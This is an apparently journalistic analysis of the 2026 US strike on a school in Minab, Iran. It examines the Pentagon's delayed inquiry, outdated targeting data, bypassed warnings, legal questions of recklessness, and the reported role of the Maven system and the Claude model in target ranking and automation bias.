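The US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run together. One of Cohen's sources said they could have. The official has a point about independence, because the outdated targeting data reportedly came from the DIA, and the agency would have been reviewing a failure that was partly its own. That is a good reason not to let the DIA assign blame, but it does not explain why no other analysts did the work.

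Cohen's sources also said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews so that only a handful of officers could read them. American commanders were still launching strikes on Iran at the time and could have used the interviews to avoid repeating the mistake.

It was unclear from outside who was holding up the report. The senators who wrote in July understood from press reports that senior Pentagon leaders were reviewing it, while Cohen reported that CENTCOM had held it since April. On 19 June, a month after Cooper's testimony, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages. NBC News expected it to address whether targeting failures had contributed to the deaths, according to WMAL. When the senators demanded the findings on 13 July, a Pentagon official said only that "the investigation is ongoing" and that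 there were no updates, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

Trump, meanwhile, said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." In a Fox News interview in July, he said old intelligence or an American mistake might "possibly" explain the strike, but suggested that images of missile fragments could be AI-generated. Asked whether he would release the findings, he said he would have to speak to the generals, and added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." By contrast, Cooper had told Congress that the inquiry was nearly complete and had never suggested that it would be inconclusive.

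In November, the Pentagon was still saying the investigation was ongoing. On 10 November, the day before a House vote on whether to impeach him, Hegseth said every operation he had overseen was lawful and called claims of civilian harm "slander", according to Turse (2026) in *Debunking Pete Hegseth’s Bullshit Impeachment Defense*.

### Is there a good case for waiting?

Pentagon officials have mostly defended the delay by saying the investigation is unfinished and the case is complex.

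One argument for waiting to comment publicly is that early official accounts of strikes are often wrong, and retracting one damages trust more than a delay does. A public verdict from senior leaders could also prejudice any disciplinary cases that follow from the inquiry. A full account might reveal how the United States collects intelligence and plans missile attacks. Iran, which is still at war with the United States, could use an admission as propaganda and learn from the details where American intelligence is weak.

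Two earlier cases help test this argument. On 3 October 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, including seven children.

| | Kunduz hospital | Kabul drone strike | Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of strike | 3 October 2015 | 29 August 2021 | 28 February 2026 |
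| People killed | 42 | 10 | 156 or 157 |
| Public admission of a mistake | 6 October 2015 (3 days) | 17 September 2021 (19 days) | None known by 5 December 2026 (280 days) |
| Summary of findings | 25 November 2015 (53 days) | 3 November 2021 (66 days) | None known |
| Redacted report released by the military | 29 April 2016 (209 days) | Not at the time | None known |

Both cases support the point about accuracy. In Kunduz, the military first spoke of possible "collateral damage" near a medical facility, then said that Afghan forces had asked for the strike. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, told the Senate Armed Services Committee only on the third day that American forces had hit the hospital by mistake. After the Kabul strike, General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, called it "righteous". General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of CENTCOM, withdrew that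 account more than two weeks later, after journalists showed that the driver of the targeted car worked for an aid group.

But in each case the military admitted the mistake long before it had fully explained it. Adam Smith reminded Cooper in May that the Pentagon used to accept initial responsibility before an investigation was over. An unfinished inquiry is a good reason to wait before saying who was at fault or why the error happened, but a much weaker reason to withhold whether the missile was American. The military could check that against its own launch records and had reportedly established it within a week.

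The need for secrecy does not justify complete silence either. The military published the Kunduz report with parts blacked out. It kept the Kabul report classified, but the Air Force's inspector general described the main findings at a press conference. The senators who wrote in July asked for a similar unclassified account of what went wrong.

The active war is a stronger argument against an admission, because Iran is a far more capable opponent than the Taliban were in 2015, and the United States was already leaving Afghanistan when it struck the car in Kabul. But American forces were still fighting around Kunduz when Campbell admitted the mistake there. Iran has also blamed the United States since the first day, so an admission would give it little new propaganda. The Pentagon could leave out the details of the targeting database, which are more sensitive.

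The Minab strike may be harder to investigate than the Kunduz one, which could justify a longer inquiry. The crew in Kunduz misidentified a building during a single night, whereas the failures behind the Minab strike reportedly went back years and involved several organisations. William McRaven, a retired admiral who once led US special operations, said in May that it had been "pretty clear from the very beginning" that the United States was probably responsible. He said the inquiry was taking longer than he would expect, but that as an outsider he could not tell whether it was too long.

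The Pentagon's conduct weakens its case for waiting. Cooper told Gillibrand in May that US forces had carried out every operation in line with the law of armed conflict, and Hegseth made a similar claim in November. Both men defended the legality of a campaign that included the Minab strike while the inquiry into the strike was still officially unfinished. Cooper also told Congress that the school stood on an active missile base, a contested claim that favours the military, but would not yet say whose missile had hit the school.

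## Why was the school hit?

The school was most likely hit because the US military still listed the building as part of the naval base next door, about ten years after it had been walled off as a school. Reporters have since described three times the military missed a chance to correct the record.

This account began with anonymous officials. In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that CENTCOM officers had created the strike coordinates from the outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources for The Washington Post (2026) also blamed an intelligence error, and those in KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* (2026) blamed old intelligence. Some of these people may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three reports may not be independent. But no one in the government has offered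 a better-supported explanation.

### How a building becomes a target

The US military usually prepares fixed targets, such as buildings, well before it attacks them. The process has roughly five steps:

1. An intelligence analyst enters the site in the targeting database, with its location and a code for what it is, such as a barracks or a fuel depot.
2. Analysts gather satellite images and other intelligence about the site, work out what an attack would achieve, and choose the exact points to hit.
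3. Other analysts vet the target, which means checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate.
4. Planners compare the site with the no-strike list and estimate how many civilians an attack would endanger.
5. Military lawyers advise on whether the attack would be lawful, and a commander approves or rejects it.

The DIA helps develop targets, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) provides and examines satellite imagery. According to The New York Times, both agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working alongside planners at the regional military commands. CENTCOM officers are responsible for checking what the agencies send them. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with NGA imagery.

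Most of the later safeguards depend on the original entry. If the database lists a building as military, planners have no obvious reason to look for it on the no-strike list, and their estimate of civilian deaths may be close to zero. A lawyer who reads the file will see a lawful target. Vetting is most likely to catch a wrong entry, because it is meant to test the intelligence itself, but it only works if someone looks at recent evidence.

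This also happened in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the target. The embassy had moved a few years earlier, and the databases that should have protected it still had the old address. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were spread too thin.

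In the Minab case, reporters have mostly learned about the database and the vetting. There appears to be no public information on whether the school was on the no-strike list, how many civilian deaths planners expected, or whether a lawyer reviewed the target.

### What the building looked like from above

In satellite images from 2013, the building was inside the walls of the naval compound. Forensic Architecture found that it had its own wall by October 2016, and The New York Times also dated the change to between 2013 and 2016. The Times also found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school now had three public entrances. Forensic Architecture saw a football pitch and assembly areas in images from August 2017, and by 2018 the outer walls were pink and blue. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

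An analyst could have seen all of this without secret intelligence. A sports pitch alone proves little, since military bases have them too, but a pitch together with a separate wall and street entrances should have prompted someone to look further.

### The entry that nobody corrected

The table shows how the building changed and what the military reportedly did about it. Independent researchers established the first two entries from satellite images. Everything about the military's conduct comes from leaks, some of it through a senators' letter that cited press reports.

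| Date | Event | Source | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | The building gains its own wall | The New York Times; Forensic Architecture | Independent |
| August 2017 | A football pitch and assembly areas are visible | Forensic Architecture | Independent |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school | Senators' letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff) | Leaked, through press reports |
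| After 2019 | Several reviews leave the database entry unchanged | Senators' letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff) | Leaked, through press reports |
| Before the strike | Commanders bypass warnings that the intelligence is old | Cohen | Leaked |
| Before the strike | CENTCOM officers create coordinates from the old data | The New York Times | Leaked |

The first missed chance came in 2019, when, according to the senators' letter, an analyst noticed that a former naval site now looked like a school. The analyst recorded this in a software tool with no link to the targeting database, so an officer who later looked up the building in the database would still have found it listed as a military site.

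Senator Tim Kaine described the failure more harshly in a letter to Hegseth on 24 July. He wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off (Kaine, 2026). This seems to go further than the reports that the other senators summarised, which describe a remark about the site, not a recommendation to remove it. It is also unclear whether anyone responsible for the database ever read the remark. Reading it and taking no action would have been a serious error of judgement, but if nobody saw it, the main fault was in the design of the system, and other corrections may also have gone unread.

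Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review follows when they do. The answers would show whether the analyst in 2019 used the wrong tool or had no proper way to raise the problem.

The military had a second chance to correct the entry in later years, when it reviewed the site several more times but didn't update it. Kaine wrote that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Nobody has explained publicly how this happened. Reviewers may have renewed the entry without looking at new images. They may also have treated the compound as a single site and confirmed that a naval base was still there, although the school was not part of the base.

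The DIA's priorities may also have contributed. The New York Times reported that the agency had historically focused less on Iran's navy than on its missiles, China or North Korea. Trump then made the navy a leading target of the war. Planners would therefore have needed many naval targets from a part of the database that analysts had neglected.

### The warnings before the strike

The third chance came when commanders were approving targets for the war. Three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen reported that senior commanders bypassed these warnings, which appeared in critical databases, and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply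 targets for the start of the war.

The warnings seem to have been about the age of the intelligence, so commanders would not have learned from them that the building was a school. If many Iranian targets had similar warnings, commanders may have seen them as routine. That would make the decision easier to understand, but it would also mean that they approved other targets on equally old information and might have made similar mistakes elsewhere.

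In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably reflected a common human error, and that they did not know why no one had double-checked the data. The newspaper noted that information sometimes goes unverified in fast-moving situations, such as the opening days of a war. In July, CNN's sources described a more serious failure, in which commanders had a reason to doubt the data and went ahead anyway.

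Haste is also a weak excuse for a strike on the first day. The United States helped choose when the war began, and Kaine referred to "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes. The senators who wrote on 13 July pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Because a building can't move, planners could have left one doubtful target for a later day with little military disadvantage.

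This account warrants caution because its sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to shift the blame from the intelligence agencies to the commanders. The senators' letter and the article in The New Arab repeat the reporting without independently confirming it. But even the US official who defended the inquiry to Cohen accepted that the failures went back years. The two versions are compatible, since a neglected database and a rushed approval could both have contributed.

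### Fewer people to protect civilians

By the time of the war, the Pentagon had also cut many of the staff whose job was to prevent this kind of mistake. In their October letter, published by the Office of Congressman Crow, House members gave figures for two groups:

- CENTCOM's CHMR staff had reportedly fallen from over 10 to one full-time person.
- The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had gone from over thirty people to seven.

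Cooper's testimony in May supports the first figure, but the House members did not give a source for the second. The Army's inspector general found more broadly that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws. One requires the Pentagon to maintain a working policy on civilian casualties, and the other requires it to run the Center of Excellence.

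Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR) procedures as a way to help commanders understand the civilian environment, identify risks and reduce them before an attack. The House members wrote that this includes knowing where schools are. A CHMR officer who compared the target list with public maps, or searched online for the sites next to the naval base, could well have found the school.

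It is much less certain that a full team would have found the error. Ten people could not have closely studied all of the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day. The building was also wrongly listed for years before the cuts, while the Pentagon was creating and expanding the CHMR programme, and nobody in the programme seems to have noticed. But a team at CENTCOM would have had a particular reason to examine Iranian targets in the weeks before the war. Bloomberg's September investigation listed the staff cuts among several causes. The cuts probably removed a chance to catch the error.

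### The Forensic Architecture and Sky News reconstruction

Leaks can suggest why the military chose the building, but independent investigators have established more about how the attack unfolded. Forensic Architecture and Sky News spent about four and a half months reconstructing the attack and published their results on 16 July.

The researchers collected videos, photographs, satellite images and survivors' accounts. They matched landmarks in the footage to known places and worked out when each clip was filmed. Using photogrammetry (taking measurements from photographs), they built a 3D model of the area that located buildings and damage. They also compared images of the site from different years to trace how the school had become separate from the compound.

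According to the reconstruction, the attack on the area began at about 11:22 a.m., and nine strikes followed within about a minute and a half. The school was the fourth building hit. The UN mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The two teams differ on some details, but both concluded that the school was hit as part of a wider attack.

Operators normally load a Tomahawk's target coordinates in advance, and nine strikes in 90 seconds suggest that the targets came from a prepared list. This fits the leaked account of an error made earlier, and makes it unlikely that someone watching the base that day saw the school and chose to attack it.

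Forensic Architecture judged that the naval compound was probably used for administrative work, which conflicts with Cooper's claim that the school was on an active cruise missile base. It also identified other civilian places nearby, including a clinic, a supermarket, a car wash and a café. If these findings are right, planners were wrong about more than one building in the area. But satellite images and videos show only part of what goes on inside a military compound, and Cooper may have intelligence that he has not published.

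The researchers also criticised what happened later that day, concluding that US forces had an opportunity to reconsider their identification of the site after the first media reports about the school and before they struck the area again. Iranian outlets began reporting the attack at 1:47 p.m., and some accounts put the second wave at around 2:30 p.m. The New York Times, however, found that the base was struck again within about two hours of the first attack, possibly before those reports appeared. The criticism is much stronger if the second wave came at around 2:30, but even then the right officers would have had only about 40 minutes to receive the Iranian reports and check them.

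### Why the UN mission called it reckless

The UN fact-finding mission agreed that the school was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from a strike on a neighbouring building. After considering what the United States knew about the risk, it concluded that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

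The mission did not find that the United States set out to kill children. Anzalone writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building, which could be read that way and so seem to contradict the leaked account of a mistake. But according to the mission's report, credible civil society organisations considered failures of verification, including the use of outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation for the strike.

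Both accounts can be true, because the officers could have been reckless in mistaking the school for a military target. In the leaked account, they meant to hit the building and believed it was part of a naval base. In the mission's account, they also knew there was a substantial risk that it was civilian, and attacked without checking properly.

The law separates three states of mind:

- Someone acts intentionally if they know a building is a school and mean to attack it.
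- Someone acts recklessly if they know there is a serious risk that it is civilian and attack anyway.
- Someone acts negligently if they do not notice the risk but should have.

Officials say that the United States "never intentionally targets civilians". Even if that is true, the strike could still have been reckless. To answer the charge of recklessness, the Pentagon would have to show what its officers knew about the age of the data and what they did to check it.

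In the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity and found that security forces had killed protesters "on a massive scale", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Critics may also question the mission's fairness, but these findings show little sympathy for Iran's government. The mission's main difficulty was access. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. They had to rely on press reports and on how obvious the school was to infer what American officers knew.

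### Was the strike a war crime?

Under international humanitarian law, a military must do everything feasible before an attack to verify that its target is a military one. Human Rights Watch argued on 12 March that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International reached a similar view from the damage, which showed that guided weapons had struck the school directly. Its *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* (2026) called this a serious breach of international humanitarian law.

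"Feasible" means practical in the circumstances, so the law allows more room for error in a sudden firefight than in a planned attack. Checking a recent satellite image of a fixed building seems feasible by any ordinary standard. The Pentagon could reply that officers had to verify over a thousand targets in a limited time, but the United States chose how many targets to attack on the first day and could have attacked fewer.

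A breach of this duty makes a state responsible, but it is not automatically a war crime. Whether it is one depends on the attacker's state of mind, and lawyers disagree about the test. When the US military published its report on the Kunduz hospital in 2016, General Votel, then head of CENTCOM, said the term "war crime" was usually reserved for intentional acts. On that view, an honest mistake about Minab would not be a war crime. The UN mission used a wider test that also has support in case law. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not through mere negligence.

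Some lawyers who are open to the mission's conclusion still wanted a fuller argument. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission found the Minab strike to be an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure of verification. The article's summary says the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

The best defence for the officers is that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander whose file described the target as a naval building and showed no sign of a problem could fairly claim to have acted in good faith. The reported warnings are the main threat to this defence. If the commanders who approved the strike saw that the intelligence was badly out of date and skipped the check to save time, the case for recklessness is strong. If they saw only a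 routine notice attached to hundreds of targets, recklessness is more debatable. If the warnings never reached them, their failure looks more like negligence.

Holding any one person responsible would also be difficult. The mission's finding was about the United States as a whole, but a criminal conviction would require proof of what a particular officer knew. The analyst in 2019 apparently knew that the site looked like a school, but may not have known that it was still a target. The commanders in 2026 reportedly knew that their information was old, but may never have heard about a school. Perhaps no one involved knew both. The interviews that CENTCOM has restricted to a handful of officers are probably the best evidence of who knew what.

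## Did artificial intelligence contribute to the strike?

AI probably contributed to the strike, but it does not seem to have caused the original mistake about the building. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the Maven Smart System recommended it for attack on the first day of the war. They also said some CENTCOM staff had trusted the software too much. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed any of this, and several former officials blame people and old data instead.

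### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence, beginning with drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and may now have about 80,000, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

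Staff used to need eight or nine separate systems for the work that Maven combines. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and other sources. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with a yellow box on the screen. An analyst can confirm or reject each label.
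3. Maven shows the targets on a map, along with friendly forces and civilian populations.
4. It produces lists of targets and ranks them by importance.
5. When a user picks a target, Maven compares the units that could attack it by distance, time and fuel, and suggests a unit and a weapon.
6. The user orders the strike in the same program and follows the results there.

A fixed building like the school could skip the second step, because it was already in the targeting database. This makes one frequently cited statistic less relevant. Air Force Times cited Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure how well the software recognises things in images, which has little bearing on a building that analysts had labelled years earlier.

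Maven's main attraction is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who helped found Project Maven, said staff had once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

Maven could, in principle, leave people more time to check each target. CSIS similarly writes that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But commanders can also use the time saved to attack more targets, and they attacked a great many in Iran.

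### What Claude reportedly did

Claude is a large language model, a type of AI that works with text, made by Anthropic. Palantir began offering it on classified networks in November 2024, and it has since supplied Maven's language features. According to Prior (2026), in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*, the Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on Claude's use, and a federal judge permanently blocked the designation in August.

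Accounts differ on how large a role Claude plays in Maven. Albergotti (2026) describes the smallest, reporting for Semafor in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents. A former Maven official quoted by CSIS said language models can also look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Klare describes a larger role, writing that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

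The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim about AI's role, that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This may credit Claude with what the whole system did. The Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed the target suggestions, coordinates and ranking to Maven, and reported that Claude made Maven faster.

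No public evidence shows that Claude processed anything about the school. Anthropic and Palantir both declined to comment to the Post in March.

### What officials have confirmed

Officials have been fairly open about the use of AI in the campaign as a whole. In his video message of 11 March, Admiral Cooper said AI tools could turn work that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference how a Maven user goes from identifying a target to attacking it.

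Defense officials have not confirmed whether AI contributed to the strike on the school. When the Post asked, Hegseth's office referred the question to CENTCOM, which declined to comment because of the investigation. Cooper's assurance about human decisions was general, and he gave it before the inquiry had examined who approved this target.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran CENTCOM, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting in Minab but that a person made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was his own assessment. He is probably right, since no one has reported otherwise, but he left the military long before the war and did not claim to have seen the findings.

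### The Bloomberg investigation

Most claims that AI helped cause the strike are now based on an investigation Bloomberg published in September 2026. Its sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review, who were closer to the evidence than the former officials other reporters had interviewed in the spring.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, gives the fullest summary of Bloomberg's article. It says investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and "an overreliance on artificial intelligence" had contributed to the strike. The first two are the database failures that other reporters had already described.

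On the staff cuts, Bloomberg added an important detail: no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school site before the strike.

The phrase about overreliance seems to cover several different things:

- Maven reduced the work of preparing proposed target lists from hours to minutes.
- The software included the school site among those it recommended for attack on the first day.
- Some CENTCOM staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.
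- Some also expected Maven to flag intelligence that was out of date or inconsistent, and for this site it did not.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's full report had been nearly complete for months. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

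Bloomberg reported that Maven informed a decision that people made, not that software ordered or carried out the attack. The published summaries omit details needed to judge the claim of "overreliance", including how many staff trusted Maven too much, whether those people handled the school, and whether planners would have left the site off the list without Maven's recommendation.

Erfan's headline therefore goes too far. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything for the strike, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg named AI as one cause among four. They may also have had reasons to emphasise it, since officers can more easily defend a mistake made with software that the whole military was using. But "overreliance" is a criticism of the people who used Maven, so it is a weak excuse.

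### Did AI propose the school as a target?

AI could have contributed in four main ways, and more than one may apply. It could have proposed the school as a target, ranked a list of targets that people had made, sped up targeting so much that checks were no longer thorough, or failed to flag evidence that the building was a school.

Some reporting supports the idea that AI proposed the school as a target. The Post reported that Maven identified targets for Operation Epic Fury and issued their precise coordinates. It also reported that the military added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and that it was unclear whether the school was one of them. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Other accounts of the preliminary findings do not include this, and Klare's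 article also cites officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

The evidence against a role for AI is stronger. Military records had listed the building as part of a naval base since before it became a school. One person told the Post that it was listed as a factory and was already an approved target. A former senior defense official said of the site, "If it wasn't already on a target list, I would be surprised."

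Albergotti's sources agreed, describing the compound as a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades. They also said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and needs it less for a building already on file.

The New York Times reported that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates, while the Post reported that Maven issued coordinates for the campaign's targets. Both could be accurate if the officers were working in Maven at the time. Either way, the building's label seems to have come from people, so AI is unlikely to have identified the school as a new target.

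### Did AI rank a list that people had made?

This is the best-supported of the four claims. The Post reported that Maven ranked targets by importance during the planning, and Bloomberg's sources said it recommended this site for the first day. Pentagon officials insist that Maven "does not independently select or remove targets", according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarised a second Bloomberg article. That does not contradict the claim, because a commander who chooses from a ranked list is still influenced by the ranking.

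The ranking's effect is harder to determine. Iran's navy was a leading target, so planners might well have attacked the compound on the first day even without software.

Schools across Iran were already closing when the missiles hit. If the site had been slightly lower on the target list and American forces had struck it the next day, the building would probably have been almost empty. That could have saved more than a hundred children even if nobody had noticed the error in the database. Nobody has published the site's rank or how Maven calculated it.

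### Did the pace make the checks too thin?

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many people can review targets at the same time. If 20 teams split the work and worked for 24 hours without a break, each would have 50 targets and about 29 minutes per target. The number of teams is an assumption, since the Pentagon has not published the real one.

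A trained analyst can compare two satellite images of a building in 29 minutes. It would be much harder in that time to find out who uses the building, search Iranian websites for mentions of it and estimate how many civilians might be inside.

However, the calculation assumes that the teams did all their checking on the day of the strikes, and they almost certainly did not. Planners had selected many of the targets before the war. The missiles hit the school within about two hours of the first bombs, so any review of the site almost certainly took place before the campaign began. With the same 20 teams working round the clock, the time for each of 1,000 targets depends heavily on when they started:

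| Time available for review | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 48 hours | 58 minutes |
| 14 days | 6 hours 43 minutes |

Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, so the first two rows give a rough idea of that final check. The third row is closer to what a military planning a war for weeks could have managed. Israel's military said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. They had struck about 8,900 targets by 11 March, so even 9,000 hours would average about an hour per target. Excluding targets found after the war began would raise that average somewhat.

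Press accounts are better evidence than arithmetic that the checks were thin. Three people familiar with the military's vetting told the Post that older targets might not have received an updated check, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Another said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at CENTCOM. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed also suggest that the checks were thin.

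The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, notes that vetting is formally optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also vetted them. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

Maven contributed to this indirectly. It can produce target lists faster than people can check them, but commanders decided how many targets to attack. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The same article, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), reports former officials' view that the software largely worked as programmed, while the people using it may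 have been unable to keep up.

The pace of strikes was also unusually high on the first day. American forces struck about 340 targets a day on average over the first 38 days, a third of the first day's rate. At that average pace, the 20 teams would have had almost three times as long for each target that day, with the same software.

### Did AI fail to flag that the building was a school?

Bloomberg's sources said some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it doesn't seem to have had a reliable way of doing this before the strike. For example, there is no sign that it could read the analyst's 2019 note about the school.

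Changes made to the Maven software after the strike suggest that such a check was possible. The Yeshiva World reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of them. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process. Palantir said the new features were meant to find "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed".

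A later improvement does not prove that the earlier version was defective. People often add safeguards after accidents that were not their fault, which is why American courts generally do not accept such changes as proof of negligence. But the improvement does weaken the idea that software could not have caught the error. Albergotti argues similarly, in AI's defence, that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. The Decoder mentions an even simpler remedy, automatically comparing each target with a service like Google Maps.

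According to Albergotti, the military already had computer vision that could compare old and new images of a site. A human reviewer normally had to notice something odd and request the comparison. This was a serious weakness in a safeguard against outdated information, because reviewers of the Minab site who relied on such information had little reason to request a comparison.

CNN's sources said alerts about old intelligence were embedded in what The New Arab called the Pentagon's "target-development platform". It is unclear from the reports whether this platform was Maven. If it was, Maven warned its users that the data was old, and the commanders who bypassed the warnings are mainly responsible for the failure. If the alerts were in another system, people who worked only in Maven may never have seen them. They could then have wrongly assumed that any target without a warning was based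 on good intelligence.

Even the improved version of Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases itself, so a person still has to act on what it flags. Some defense officials and outside experts remain worried that old intelligence could lead to another such strike.

### Would it have happened without AI?

Artificial intelligence could have contributed to the strike, but the Belgrade embassy bombing involved a similar error and no AI. The officials who spoke to the New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to be a cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists.

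*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) offers a more careful version of this view. Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks bad data probably led to the strike and that blaming the technology would be a mistake, even if an inquiry confirms that AI played a role. She blames how the Pentagon designs its process for making targeting decisions. But she also argues that AI can magnify old errors, because it lets people act on bad data faster and with more confidence.

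The evidence that humans alone were to blame is weaker than it first appears. Albergotti's article came out on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, and much of it describes what reviewers "would have" done under normal practice. Later reports from CNN and Bloomberg suggest that normal practice was not followed. The officials who spoke to the New York Times were describing preliminary findings, while Bloomberg's sources spoke six months later and could draw on the review itself.

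The database error was also not the only cause of the strike, since the entry had been wrong for about ten years without leading to any deaths. For the error to lead to a strike, someone had to put the site on the target list for the first day, and everyone who might have checked the entry had to miss the error or not look. AI could have affected both the site's selection and the checks, even though it had no part in the original mistake.

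There is little evidence that AI makes this kind of targeting safer in practice. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased after the military introduced Maven. That alone does not show that Maven caused the increase, and the software has changed a great deal since. Still, the Somalia findings do not support the expectation that AI will prevent mistakes like the one in Minab.

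### Does human approval amount to control?

Hegseth, Cooper and Petraeus have all stressed that humans make the final decisions. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its report, witnesses said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They worried that the software may produce targets faster than people can confirm them.

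Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when one's job is to check it. Crootof gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, killing 290 people. By her account, a human was in the loop throughout, but the ship's combat system showed the plane with a fighter jet's icon, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the icon.

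People who support military AI share this worry. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, warned of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

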